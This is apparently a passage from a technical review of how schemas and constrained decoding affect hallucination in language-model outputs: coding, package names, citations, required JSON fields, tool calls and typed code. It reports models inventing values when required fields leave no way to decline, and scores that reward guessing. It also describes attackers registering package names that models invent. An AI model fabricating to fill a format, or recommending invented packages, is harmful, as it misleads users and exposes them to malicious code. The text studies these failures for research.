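It is less clear whether the candidates improved the choice of real codes, because two scores moved in opposite directions. Precision fell from around 70% to between 16% and 20%, but the average overlap for each code between the text a model had coded and the text in the reference rose from 5–9% to 12–15%. Agreement with the reference was low by both measures. A list of five also rules out a correct answer when the right term isn't on it.

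Choosing from a list can work much better when the task is simpler. *Large language models as medical code selectors* describes a test in which 33 models chose primary-care codes from search results. Most invented almost no codes, and 28 reached an F1 above 0.8. However, the models seldom declined to choose, and some selected a code even for an unintelligible expression, so the code was real and on the list but nothing in the input supported it.

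Other errors with real codes come from misreading the record. In *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025), a model mistook a haemoglobin result for haemoglobin A1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, and gave the patient a diabetes code. In *Large language models for extraction of OPS-codes from operative reports*, a study of brain tumour surgery, the most common model error was adding a code for skull repair, apparently because the reports described in detail how surgeons put back the piece of bone they had removed. Both codes exist, so checking them against the official list would not catch these errors.

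The list also needs maintenance. In Born and colleagues' tests without candidates, around 4% of the distinct codes were real but retired. With candidates, the share was still about 0.6%, which suggests that the program had retrieved some retired terms.

### Software packages

Programmers install ready-made software packages by name from public registries, and models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register the invented name and upload malicious code under it. Anyone who follows the model's advice then installs that code.

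*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) prevents this with a closed list of 706,618 names from PyPI, the main registry of Python packages. When a model writes an install command, a program blocks every token that cannot lead to a listed name. For example, a model asked to install Protocol Buffers, a data format, can no longer write "google-protobuf", a plausible but unlisted name.

The researchers tested five models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, released in 2023 and 2024. Without the block, the models invented between 3% and 8% of the packages they recommended. On a second set of tasks, the two models tested invented 16% and 26%. With the block, every rate fell to zero. Putting retrieved package names in the prompt was much less effective, lowering one model's rate from 8.4% to 5.8% and slightly raising another's.

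Nobody measured how often the real package was the wrong one for the task. The models' scores on HumanEval, a programming test, stayed the same, but this is weak evidence about their choice of packages, because the block acts only after an install command. One model, CodeLlama, recommended 1,514 packages with the block and 1,004 without it. The extra names were all real, but some may have been poor substitutes for names that the program had blocked.

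Another experiment suggests that relevance is a serious problem. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, asked eight small open models to recommend packages for 4,000 tasks. The models invented about 30% of the names under normal settings and 18% when the prompt included retrieved names. The researchers derived each task from the description of a real package, then measured how many recommendations were that package or one of the most similar ones. Averaged over several methods of generation, only 13% to 15% were, although most of the names existed. This measure is strict, since it compares each recommendation with at most ten packages and a task may have other good solutions. Still, the result shows that the share of useful names can be far lower than the share of real ones.

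*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) repeated earlier tests on newer models and found that they do better but still invent package names. A closed list solves this problem only if every package on the list is safe. Once an attacker registers an invented name, the next copy of the registry will include it, and a list made from that copy will allow it. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) recommends checking names against packages published before the model's training ended. This would exclude names that attackers registered later, but also new packages from honest programmers. It would not exclude malicious packages published before the cutoff.

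### Citations

Models also invent references to publications. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) summarises a study by Walters and Wilder, who checked 636 references from short literature reviews and found that GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. Such references also appear in real papers. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) reports that an investigation of 300 submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, found at least one AI hallucination in 60 of them.

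Like a triple, a reference can be false even when each of its parts is real. Walters and Wilder found that invented references often paired real authors with fictitious titles. Separate closed lists of authors and journals would therefore not be enough. The program needs a list of whole records that give each title with its actual authors, journal and year.

The tool in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) works this way, fetching complete records from a citation service so that the model does not have to write them. Similar systems have consistently reduced both invented references and errors in individual fields. No list of publications is complete, so a missing record does not prove that a reference is invented. The checking system in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) was also less accurate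 on real cases (90%) than on artificial test cases (97%).

A real reference can still be the wrong one. The same paper describes a test in which GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 suggested references for passages whose citations had been removed. Only 64% to 68% of the suggestions existed. The real ones tended to be famous, with a median of 1,326 more citations than the papers originally cited. Restricting the models to a list of real publications would have removed the invented references, but it would not have ensured that the suggested papers supported the passages.

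### Answers restricted to facts in a graph

The strictest constraint lets a model use only whole facts from a database. *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (2024) applies the prefix tree to paths of one or more connected triples in a knowledge graph. Given a question, the model must write a path that exists in the graph before answering. The stated aim is to "eliminate the hallucination" in this kind of reasoning.

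For a question q, a path w and an answer a, the probability of writing both the path and the answer is

P(a, w | q) = P(w | q) × P(a | q, w)

The tree sets the first factor to zero for every path that is not in the graph. It does not restrict the second factor, the probability of the answer given the path, so the model can write a genuine path and draw the wrong conclusion from it. *Decoding on Graphs* (2024) describes a similar method that lifts the constraint after each complete triple, so the model can also write any text between triples.

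A path that exists in the graph may also be irrelevant to the question. Suppose someone asks where Anna Keller lived. The port graph has no "lives in" link for her, but it records that she attended the dockers' meeting and that the meeting took place in Port Ellis. The model can follow this path and answer "Port Ellis". Both triples are in the graph and the archive page supports them, but neither shows where she lived. Annotators in the UniProt study, where the models answered by querying a database, also found wrong paths among the common errors.

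Stored facts can also be out of date. Li and colleagues give an example from a January 2026 copy of Wikidata, where the latest figure for Apple's employees is 164,000, from 2022. A model that gives this as the current number may be wrong even though it repeats the fact in the graph exactly.

Finally, the graph itself may be wrong, as about a quarter of NELL's facts were. If an earlier extraction had invented the Halden company's seat in Port Ellis and added it to the port graph, a model restricted to that graph could repeat the invention but not correct it, even if it had learned the right address in training, because no path in the graph leads to that address.

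## How a schema can produce false statements

A schema can lead a model to state things it would not state in ordinary prose. This can happen when the document gives no value for a required field, when none of the permitted relations fits, or when a triple has no place for a word such as "allegedly".

### Required fields and unanswerable questions

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, gave thirteen models questions they could not answer from their input. In one set of trials, the model received a social media post with its engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but none of the replies' text, and had to describe how people were reacting. Any concrete answer is an invention, because the counts do not show what the replies say.

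The post and the question stayed the same, and only the format of the answer changed:

- In prose, the model wrote two to four sentences and could say that it had no information.
- In JSON with an escape value, it could enter "insufficient evidence" for a category and null for a list or a piece of text.
- In JSON with required fields, it had to choose a sentiment from a fixed list, name a minimum number of themes and quote a representative reaction.

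A program scored the JSON answers by checking whether they gave concrete values for these fields. A language model judged the prose answers, and a second model agreed with it in 93% of cases. The table shows the percentage of fabricated answers, based on 40 trials per model and format (53 for Claude Opus 4.8 in the two JSON formats). The models that used the escape value most often come first. GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models are commercial, and the other nine are open.

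| Model | Prose | JSON with escape value | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 (refused 39 of 53) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 (refused 40 of 40) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |
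| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3.5 2B (each) | 100 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 shows the effect most clearly. It invented a reaction every time with required fields, once in 40 trials in prose, and never with an escape value. With required fields, for example, it reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had not seen.

The 100% in the last column is partly a matter of definition. If a schema has no value for missing evidence, every record that conforms to it contains a fabrication. The column therefore measures how often a model refuses to fill in the schema. Claude Haiku always refused and explained in prose why it could not complete the fields honestly. A program that requires JSON would treat that reply as an error.

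A second set of trials used 20 customer support tickets. Each gave details such as the priority and the number of earlier contacts, but said that nobody had transcribed the call. GPT-5.5 again fabricated nothing when it answered in prose or had an escape value. When the fields were required, it chose a sentiment for the customer in all 20 trials, typically "frustrated", and invented complaints in 3. It never invented a quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in the text field. These counts contradict the paper's abstract, which says that the model "quotes customers it never heard".

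Required fields with a fixed list of values are the main risk, because a model has no room to add a disclaimer. A disclaimer in a text field can also mislead, since a search for customers' words would return "no quote available" as if a customer had said it.

None of the Claude models invented anything about the tickets. Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose, while Opus returned a small JSON record of its own design with the status "insufficient_data". All four commercial models filled in every field correctly when the ticket included a transcript, so general caution doesn't explain the refusals. Sonnet's results are still odd, because it invented a crowd's mood in 90% of trials but never a customer's. Usman suggests that safety training may lead models to treat words attributed to one person as more harmful than a summary of a crowd. He adds that the ticket form asks for a verbatim quotation,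 which may make the problem more obvious to the model.

In another test, constrained decoding prevented the models from refusing in prose. Five open models fabricated in 98% to 100% of trials without an escape value and in 100% with one. They used the escape value 12 times for the level of controversy, but never for the sentiment, the themes or the quoted reaction. Usman concludes that the models "decline to spend it where it costs them an answer", but the counts can't establish that motive. A post about a popular product may make "positive" a likely next word, while nothing in it suggests a level of controversy.

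### How much of this the format caused

For most of the thirteen models, the table gives little support to Usman's central claim that "the form itself causes hallucination". The nine open models already fabricated in an average of 91% of prose trials, so required fields could raise that average by at most nine points. The fabrication rate rose by more than 20 points from prose to required fields for only two models, GPT-5.5 (98 points) and Gemma 4 e4B (35 points). It fell for Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet.

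Prose and JSON answers also differ in ways other than format. The JSON record requires several separate claims, while a few sentences of prose can stay vague, and different judges scored the two kinds of answer. Comparing the two JSON formats is cleaner because they differ mainly in whether they include an escape value. Removing the escape value raised fabrication from 0% to 100% for GPT-5.5 and from 60% to 100% for Gemma 4 26B. For Haiku, it lowered fabrication from 58% to 0% because the model stopped filling in the form. Fabrication rates for the other ten models changed by eight points or less.

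The experiment therefore shows that a required field can make a model invent an answer when it would otherwise have declined to give one, and that this effect can be very large. It does not show that the effect is common, because most of the models tested seldom declined in any format.

The study has other limits as evidence about working pipelines. Usman worked alone, in English, with invented posts and tickets. He reached the commercial models through the command-line tools Codex and Claude Code, which may add hidden instructions. He argues that such instructions would only weaken the measured effect, but instructions written for a coding tool might instead make a model follow formats more closely, which would strengthen it. All the commercial models in the table now have successors. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reliably chose "cannot determine" for three of the four attributes in Wang and Song's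 experiment with famous names, while Sonnet 4.6 used the escape value in only 10% of Usman's trials with posts. The two tasks differ too much to measure progress between the models, but the older model's figure may not apply to the newer one.

### Blank fields in real documents

Real forms have blank fields too. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (July 2026) tested 14 systems on 370 business documents, including tax forms, invoices and oil-drilling permits. The documents include many blank fields, which systems should return as null. This benchmark is also called *ExtractBench*, but it is unrelated to the older one by Ferguson and colleagues.

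They describe inventing a value for a blank field as the typical failure on densely filled forms. One example is a payment notice from Medi-Cal, California's health programme for people on low incomes. Each claim on the notice has a status, such as "approves" or "denies", but the status field for individual service lines is blank. Two of the four systems left the field blank, one copied the claim's status into it, and GPT-5.4 Nano filled it with part of a heading. The copied status is the harder error to notice because it is a permitted value and appears on the same page.

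The benchmark does not give a separate rate for such inventions, but the overall scores set a rough limit. The two best systems scored about 95% on dense documents, so all their errors, including misread and missing values, affected about one value in twenty. That is far below the 100% in *PhantomFill*. One plausible reason is that these systems could return null.

People checked 16,534 items on the scanned forms, and about 16% of those have no location on the page, mostly because the field is blank. Counting how often each system filled those fields would give the missing rate and be a much better test than invented posts. It would be useful for someone outside LlamaIndex to do the counting, because the company produced the benchmark and its own product ranks first.

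### Scores that reward guessing

The benchmark's scoring can reward guessing. If the field is blank, only null is correct, but if the document has a value, null scores the same as a wrong answer. Suppose a smudged field on an old form has a 20% chance of being blank, and if it has a value, the model's best guess is right half the time. Returning null is correct in 20% of cases, and guessing is correct in 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. Guessing scores better, although it puts a wrong value in the database 60% of the time.

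Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make a general version of this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can then only help, and developers who train and select models for high scores end up with models that guess. The proposed remedy is a stated penalty for errors. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of

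p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from guessing is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% sure.

*SO-Bench* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models turn images such as menus and charts into JSON records. Its main score is the share of the reference fields that the output matches. The researchers acknowledge that a model could add many fields that are not in the reference and still score highly. In one experiment, they used this score to train a small model. The reward was the score squared, reduced by a fifth if the record broke the schema. An unreadable record received a reward of −0.1.

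Suppose the reference has ten fields and the model matches eight, for a reward of 0.8² = 0.64. A lucky guess at a ninth field raises the reward to 0.81. A wrong guess leaves it at 0.64, and so does an invented value for an optional field that the reference omits. Guessing therefore never lowers the reward as long as the record obeys the schema. Training on this reward raised the share of valid records from 58.7% to 72.0% and the share of matching fields from 45.6% to 47.1%. Feng and colleagues did not count invented values before and after training, so it is unknown whether the training also taught the model to invent more.

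The guessing argument does not fully explain the results in *PhantomFill*. GPT-5.5 declined to guess in prose and whenever it had an escape value, so it had evidently learned in training to admit missing evidence in some settings. Usman's explanation is that developers train models to treat a format as a strict rule and an admission of ignorance as a preference, so they follow the format when the two conflict. This fits the results for GPT-5.5, but the experiment did not vary how any model was trained.

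### When no permitted relation fits

A list of relations, like a list of sentiments, can lack a needed option. Suppose a program asks a model which relation joins each pair of names on a page. The page says that the Harbour Board turned down Anna Keller's application, but the only relation permitted for the two is "works for". Without a "no relation" option, even a better model would have to give a false answer.

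By the earlier count, the ontology permits a relation between 4,466 pairs of the expert's entities in the Lonquén texts from the Chilean archive, but the texts would support only about 242 relations. If a model had to choose a relation for every permitted pair, at least 4,224 of its answers, or about 95%, would be false.

Adding a "no relation" option means the model no longer has to link every pair, but so many pairs are unrelated that even a low error rate produces many false relations. If the model found all 242 real relations and wrongly linked just 5% of the other pairs, it would add 211 false relations, and nearly half of the graph would be wrong. A study that reports only how often a model labels related pairs correctly would not count these errors.

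A repair step that replaces the model's wording with the closest permitted relation can introduce the same error after extraction. Zeng, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *LEC-KG*, used such a step on Chinese reports about the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. Without a fixed list, their model produced more than 200 relation phrases, many of them synonyms such as "locatedIn" and "situatedAt". The researchers reduced these to 89 relations in eight categories.

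Replacing "situatedAt" with "locatedIn" is harmless, but using the closest relation on the list can sometimes change the meaning. One example in the paper's prompt is the sentence "Climate change exacerbated drought." The list includes "exacerbates", so the model can record the sentence faithfully. If the list had only "causes", choosing the closest match would produce the stronger claim that climate change caused the drought.

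The repair step in *LEC-KG* has a safeguard against this. The model receives the triple, the words that support it and the permitted relations, and if it answers that none of the relations is suitable, the program discards the triple. But the model receives only the relations in the category it chose earlier. If that category is wrong, the options don't include the right relation, and the safeguard works only if the model rejects them all.

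Zeng and colleagues do not report how many relations this step replaced or how many of the replacements were right, but they do compare two simpler methods. When a program mapped freely extracted relations onto the permitted ones, 19.85% of the resulting triples matched the experts' list. When the model chose directly from the permitted relations, with five worked examples, 24.16% matched. Mapping afterwards was somewhat less precise. However, both figures count any fact missing from the experts' list as an error, so they do not measure how many false triples came from forcing a relation to fit.

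### Allegations, denials and dates

A triple can also be false because of what it leaves out. Suppose the port archive holds this record of an inquiry: "In May 1931 Constable Reed alleged that Anna Keller took part in the raid on the customs shed. Miss Keller denied it and said that she had left the Halden Shipping Company in April."

A model using the port ontology might extract two triples:

- (Anna Keller, took part in, raid on the customs shed)
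- (Anna Keller, works for, Halden Shipping Company)

Both satisfy the type constraints, and all the names appear on the page. But the page records only that a constable made an accusation and that Keller said she no longer worked for the company. The ontology has no relation for accusing, denying or leaving, so a model that follows the ontology must omit these facts or distort them.

The accusation can also pass a careless source check. The words "Anna Keller took part in the raid on the customs shed" appear verbatim on the page, so a program that searches for a matching quotation would find one. An entailment test on the same fragment would also accept the triple. The test could reject it only if the fragment included "Constable Reed alleged that".

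This problem is more serious in an archive of state crimes. In the Chilean ontology, the relation "Individual is related to event" links an officer to a killing whether a court convicted him or a single witness named him. A reader can learn which it was only from the attached summary.

A better record treats the accusation as a claim and stores who made it:

| Part of the record | Value |
|---|---|
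| Claim | (Anna Keller, took part in, raid on the customs shed) |
| Asserted by | Constable Reed |
| Denied by | Anna Keller |
| Date of the statement | May 1931 |
| Finding of the inquiry | not stated |

Researchers who work on cultural heritage often face this problem, because scholars disagree about who made an object, when, and whether it is genuine. *Knowledge Graphs Generation from Cultural Heritage Texts* (Schimmenti, Pasqual and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Donation of Constantine, a document in which a fourth-century Roman emperor supposedly gave the Pope authority over Rome and the western empire. In the fifteenth century, Lorenzo Valla showed that its Latin belonged to a later period, but scholars took centuries to accept this. Wikipedia describes the arguments at length, while Wikidata lists the document only as a "historical forgery".

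In this case the short version leaves out the reasons for the verdict, but it is still true because the debate is over. The same kind of label would mislead readers about a painting whose attribution is still in dispute, or about Keller.

The heritage projects that Schimmenti and colleagues review keep such information in a graph in several ways. A named graph groups triples under an identifier, so further triples can record who asserted the group and when. RDF-star, an extension of the web standard for triples, lets one triple be the subject of another, as in ((Anna Keller, took part in, raid on the customs shed), asserted by, Constable Reed). Wikidata attaches qualifiers, such as a date, to a statement and ranks competing statements.

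These devices help only if people use them and searches take them into account. Schimmenti and colleagues cite research showing that people who enter heritage data in Wikidata underuse its ranks. Large catalogues such as Europeana usually give one version of the facts and leave disagreements to the free-text description. Even if a program stored the claim about Keller in a named graph, a historian who searched for everyone who took part in the raid, without asking who had said so, could still find Keller in the results.

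Language models can do some of this work. Schimmenti and colleagues built a pipeline that reads Wikipedia articles about disputed objects and extracts the scholars, their hypotheses and their evidence. They tested it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini, all released in 2024 or early 2025. F1 scores were 0.95 to 0.97 for evidence, 0.7 to 0.8 for entities such as the scholars involved, and 0.65 to 0.75 for hypotheses. The hypothesis score, the lowest of the three, matters most for a record like Keller's, because a hypothesis is what somebody claims is true. The researchers conclude that people still need to review the output. Newer models may well do better, but more detailed records give a model more fields to get wrong.

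### Changes to the schema and their effects

The simplest remedy is to add an escape value to every required field, as Díaz and colleagues did for a person's role by permitting "unspecified". For GPT-5.5, this one change reduced fabrication from 100% to 0%. Usman also proposes a program that checks schemas for required category fields without an escape value. The program would have missed some of the paper's 100% results, although he says it would have caught them all. Six of the open models fabricated in every trial even with an escape value, and the program would have approved the schema they were given.

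Another experiment suggests that small models can use an escape value if the schema presents it differently. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, asked three small models 1,000 questions, each with five retrieved passages. Constrained decoding enforced a JSON record with a separate "decision" field, set to either "answer" or "abstain". When none of the passages contained the answer, models instructed to abstain if the information was insufficient answered at most 1% of the questions.

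Two of the three models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, were also tested in *PhantomFill*, where they fabricated in every trial despite an enforced schema with an escape value. The instruction to abstain was probably not the main reason for the difference, since both models answered less than 4% of the unanswerable questions even without it. Models may abstain more reliably when a separate field records whether they can answer than when the escape value is one option in a list of sentiments. The questions also differed in difficulty, because it is easier to notice that a passage does not name a singer than that a popular post does not reveal its readers' mood. Testing the *PhantomFill* posts with a decision field could separate these explanations.

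When the passages did contain the answer, the instruction to abstain reduced the share of questions the models answered from 91.7% to 79.3%. Slightly less than half of the lost answers had been correct. That reduction may be acceptable for an archive where a false accusation does more harm than a missing fact.

Abstention also did little to protect against a wrong source. In another condition, Setiawan replaced the right answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one, such as a different singer's name. With the same instruction, the models answered 42% of these questions on average, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. An extraction pipeline that repeated such an error would be reporting its source faithfully, as with the wrong town for the dockers' meeting. Only 3% of the answers were correct. The remaining third or so matched neither the planted error nor the truth, even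 though the models could have abstained.

An instruction not to infer is less reliable when the schema has no escape value. Usman told six models not to infer any sentiment and gave each ten trials with required fields. Four continued to fabricate exactly as before. Phi-4 stopped completely, but only by writing null where the schema did not permit it. Constrained decoding would have prevented those nulls. Claude Opus had mostly refused even without the instruction.

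Enforcement therefore stops some models from breaking the format when they cannot fill it in honestly, which removes a protection. A developer can restore it by permitting a second kind of record that contains only a status and a reason, like the one Opus produced for the tickets. Usman recommends training models to produce such records, but none of the studies described here, including his, tested a schema that permits them.

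Capable models can also be given the schema in the prompt without enforcement. Feng and colleagues compared this with enforcement by the provider on about 1,200 images. With the schema only in the prompt, between 92.4% and 99.9% of the records from six GPT and Gemini models were valid, and the share of matching fields was 1.7 to 5.1 percentage points higher than with enforcement. The score does not penalise invented extras, so it measures accuracy on information in the image and is only indirect evidence about invention.

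For relations, the equivalent of an escape value is a "no relation" option, together with a repair step that may discard a triple. Showing the model the relevant text during repair also helps. When Zeng and colleagues stopped retrieving the sentences that mention both entities, precision fell from 34.8% to 28.5% and recall from 39.0% to 22.3%. They list the fixed set of relations as another guard against hallucination, but did not test the system without it. A pipeline can also store the model's original wording next to the permitted relation, so that a historian could see that "works for" had replaced "applied to".

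The fields for the speaker, the date and any denial each need an option such as "not stated". If "asserted by" is a required field and the page has only "it was alleged", a model may fill the field with the name of a constable mentioned nearby.

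## Schemas in AI outputs beyond extraction

Developers use schemas for much more than extraction. A model that calls a calendar program, passes search results to a user or writes code also produces text in a fixed format, and one might expect a schema to keep errors out of that text too. Written out, the argument has four premises:

- The model can express the answer in a fixed vocabulary.
- There is a source to check the answer against.
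- Errors tend to break the schema.
- The model may leave a blank.

If all four conditions hold, the schema excludes most errors, a source check can find many of the rest, and the model is not forced to invent facts. If the vocabulary is too small, the schema drops or distorts true content. Without a source, nobody can tell a true answer from a false one that also fits the schema. The share of errors the schema catches depends on how many of them violate it. A model that may not leave a field blank has to fill it even when it doesn't have the answer.

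Extraction has a source and can allow blanks, but pages often contain facts that the schema can't express, and many extraction errors obey the type rules. Other outputs differ from extraction in different ways:

| Output | Fixed vocabulary | Source | Errors break the schema | Blank allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | yes | partly, the user's request | seldom in most models | if the model may decline to call |
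| Restated tool results | yes | yes, the tool's data | seldom in some models, often in others | usually, as an empty table |
| Program code | yes | tests, where they exist | about one failure in eight | seldom |
| Open questions and long prose | no | sometimes | hardly ever | yes, in prose |

### Tool calls

A tool call is a short record in which a model names a function, such as one that creates calendar entries, and fills in its arguments. A program then runs the function. The functions and their arguments form a fixed vocabulary, so tool calls seem well suited to a schema.

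Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested small open models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark of tool calls. The models wrote their calls with and without an enforced schema, in five runs of 40 requests. A call was correct if its function and arguments matched the expected ones. Each run also had 40 requests that no available function suited, so the right response was to make no call.

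| Model | Valid calls: free → enforced | Correct calls: free → enforced | Made no call when none was suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 84.5% → 100% | 52.0% → 57.5% | 91.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% → 100% | 55.5% → 55.5% | 79.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% → 100% | 54.5% → 54.5% | 46.0% |

For Llama and Mistral, the schema did not improve correctness. Almost half of their calls were wrong, and every wrong call was valid. For Qwen3 8B, 31 more calls out of 200 were valid (a rise of 0.155), but only 11 more were correct (0.055). Verma suggests that those 11 already had the right content in a form that the parser rejected, which fits the gains from enforcement on receipts described earlier. Valid but wrong calls rose from 65 to 85, so a program that runs every valid call would have run 20 more wrong ones.

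Enforcement can also reduce accuracy. In Ray's calendar test, all calls were valid with or without enforcement, but enforcement cut the share of correct calls by almost half. Accuracy stayed at 91.5% when the model wrote the calls without enforcement and a program then repackaged them.

A closed list of function names would catch calls to functions that don't exist, but such calls seem to be rare. *Tool-Existence Hallucination Is Tier-Dependent and Intra-Family Non-Monotonic on BFCL Multi-Turn* reports 14 invented names in 973 cases for Qwen3 models and none for Anthropic's models. Replying to these calls with a one-line structured error message removed all 14.

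Blanks matter more in function calling, where the equivalent is making no call. Mistral called a function in 54% of the cases where none was suitable. Verma gives only one such figure per model, so the effect of the schema on it is unknown. But a schema that accepts only calls would have raised the error rate to 100% for all three models, just as a required field does in extraction.

Verma left a fourth model out of the comparison because the scoring program could not read the model's format. The program scored only 10.5% of the model's calls as correct, but it also scored the model as correctly making no call in 97.5% of the cases where none was suitable. In some of those cases, the model had presumably made a call that the program failed to recognise.

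### Agents that restate tool results

After a tool runs, a model often has to present the results. This should be the easiest case for a schema, because the model has a complete and correct source and only needs to copy it.

In the 2026 workshop paper *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, Hoang measured this copying in a commercial travel agent. The model received a list of flights and a fixed instruction to present them. Hoang ran 50 queries with each of four ways of delivering the results, for 200 trials in all. In three of the four, the model wrote the table itself, as Markdown (a simple text format), as a block of JSON, or under the provider's own schema setting. The average share of correct fields for these three was between 0.87 and 0.89, too close to tell them apart.

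The errors included wrong times, shortened names and missing rows. A schema can require a departure time, but 14:25 and 12:45 both satisfy it, whichever is correct. The formats did differ on the largest tables, where only the schema setting still returned results, with a delay one and a half times as long as usual.

In the fourth condition, a program sent the tool's data straight to the user's screen, alongside the model's text. This gave 100% fidelity "by construction", because the model no longer copied the data, and took about a quarter of the time that Markdown did. The user still depends on the airline data being right and on the model having searched for the right flights.

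Hoang's *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026) extends the comparison to conversations in which users narrow down their results, for example to afternoon flights. In one version of the agent, the model filtered the flights itself and wrote each new table in a set output format. In the other, the model only chose the filter settings, and a program filtered the stored data and displayed the rows. Over 339 scored turns with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the first version got 45.7% entirely right and the second 92.3%. A single missing row made the whole turn wrong. With partial credit, the scores were 82.7% and 98.2%.

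Accuracy depended mostly on the size of the table. Hoang took the first rows of six long flight lists and asked for the afternoon departures each time. The model's own tables were right in 83% of runs with 5 rows and in 6% with 100 rows. The filtering program was right in all 93 runs. Stronger models handled longer tables better, but even Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only half the time at 198 rows.

An audit of 99 failed turns from the experiments on table size found that in 96 of them the model had included the wrong set of flights, though nearly every value in the table was real. In one conversation it showed 55 of 74 flights, and when the user then asked for the afternoon ones, it returned 45 instead of 11. Neither type rules nor a closed list of real flights can detect this kind of error, though such a list might have caught the garbled flight identifiers that appeared in 25 of 943 turns.

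Other models made errors that do break a schema. GPT-4o mini often produced unreadable JSON partway through a table, and Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes left out the required list of flights. A format check would flag both errors but could not supply the missing flights.

Hoang works for the company that runs the travel agent and has deployed the better version. That version uses the same filtering program that produced the reference answers, so a bug in the program would count only against the other version. Such a bug is unlikely to explain much of the gap, given the hand audit of the 99 failures against the flight data.

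Wholly invented tables appeared only when the search results had never reached the model. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) shows that the form of a failed result matters too. In an experiment with four models and 27 tasks, a tool returned either misleading partial data or an explicit refusal. The agents fabricated in 35.2% of cases after the partial data and 16.0% after the refusal. A clear "no data" from the tool therefore works somewhat like an escape value in a schema, although it does not stop all invention.

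Passing structured data between the steps of an agent's work may reduce unsupported claims. *BatchDAG* (2026) describes a system that answers business questions in several steps. The system made an average of 10.9 unsupported claims per query when the steps passed on JSON rows, and 14.9 when they passed on prose summaries. With only 12 queries, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.107). If it is real, the likely reason is that the rows preserve the original data and each value can be traced to a database query, while a summary loses details that later steps need. JSON filled with model-written summaries would not have this benefit, because it would not keep the source data available.

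### Program code

Types do more in programming than in extraction. In TypeScript, for example, variables and functions have types, and a compiler rejects code that combines them wrongly. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, built a decoder that enforces these rules while a model writes. It blocks any token that would make it impossible to complete the program without a type error.

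In one of their examples, a variable called "num" holds a number, and the model passes it to a function that accepts only text. Without the decoder, CodeLlama 34B treated "num" as text, and the program did not compile. With the decoder, it added ".toString()", which converts the number to text, and completed the program correctly.

The researchers tested six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on two sets of short programming problems. When the models wrote new programs, the decoder removed 74.8% of compile errors on one set and 56.0% on the other. Enforcing only the grammar would have removed at most 9.0% and 4.8%, because about 94% of compile errors were type errors. Errors in extracted facts break a schema's type rules far less often.

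The share of programs that passed their tests rose much less, by a relative 3.5% for new programs and 5.0% for translations from another language. Qwen2.5 32B, for example, went from 79.6% to 81.8% on one problem set. The relative gain was 37.0% when the models repaired programs that did not compile, a task where type errors were the main obstacle.

The gains are small because most wrong programs compile. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) repeated the test ten times with each of the same six models. The table shows three of the models at the lowest randomness setting. The last column is calculated from the unconstrained figures.

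| Model | Compiles: free → constrained | Passes tests: free → constrained | Failing programs that compile anyway (free) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 91.8% → 90.7% | 35.7% → 32.0% | 87% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 92.6% → 94.9% | 50.3% → 46.5% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 98.1% → 90.9% | 82.3% → 72.3% | 89% |

A compiler is close to the ideal check from the earlier calculation, because it never rejects a program that would have passed its tests. But here it catches only 11% to 15% of wrong programs. Discarding every program that fails to compile would lower Qwen's share of wrong programs from 17.7% to 16.1%.

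Enforcing the types made the results worse for Biagiola and colleagues, while Mündler and colleagues had found an improvement with the same decoder. Mündler and colleagues applied the decoder only to programs that had failed to compile without it, so it could not break a working program. Biagiola and colleagues applied it from the first token. The decoder supports only part of TypeScript, and it rejected 982 of 4,231 programs by Gemma 2 2B that the real compiler had accepted.

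One of these programs counted palindromes with a function, "isPalindrome", that it defined further down. TypeScript allows a function to be used before its definition, but the decoder does not. After the model wrote "is", the decoder steered it to "isNaN", an existing function that tests whether a value is not a number. The resulting program was well typed but incorrect. The Harbour Board example showed the same effect in extraction.

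Enforcement did help when the set of rules was complete. Biagiola and colleagues also tested TOML, a simple configuration file format whose grammar a program can check in full. Enforcing that grammar raised the share of correct files by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a small one. When the researchers removed features from the grammar, performance fell by as much as 97%.

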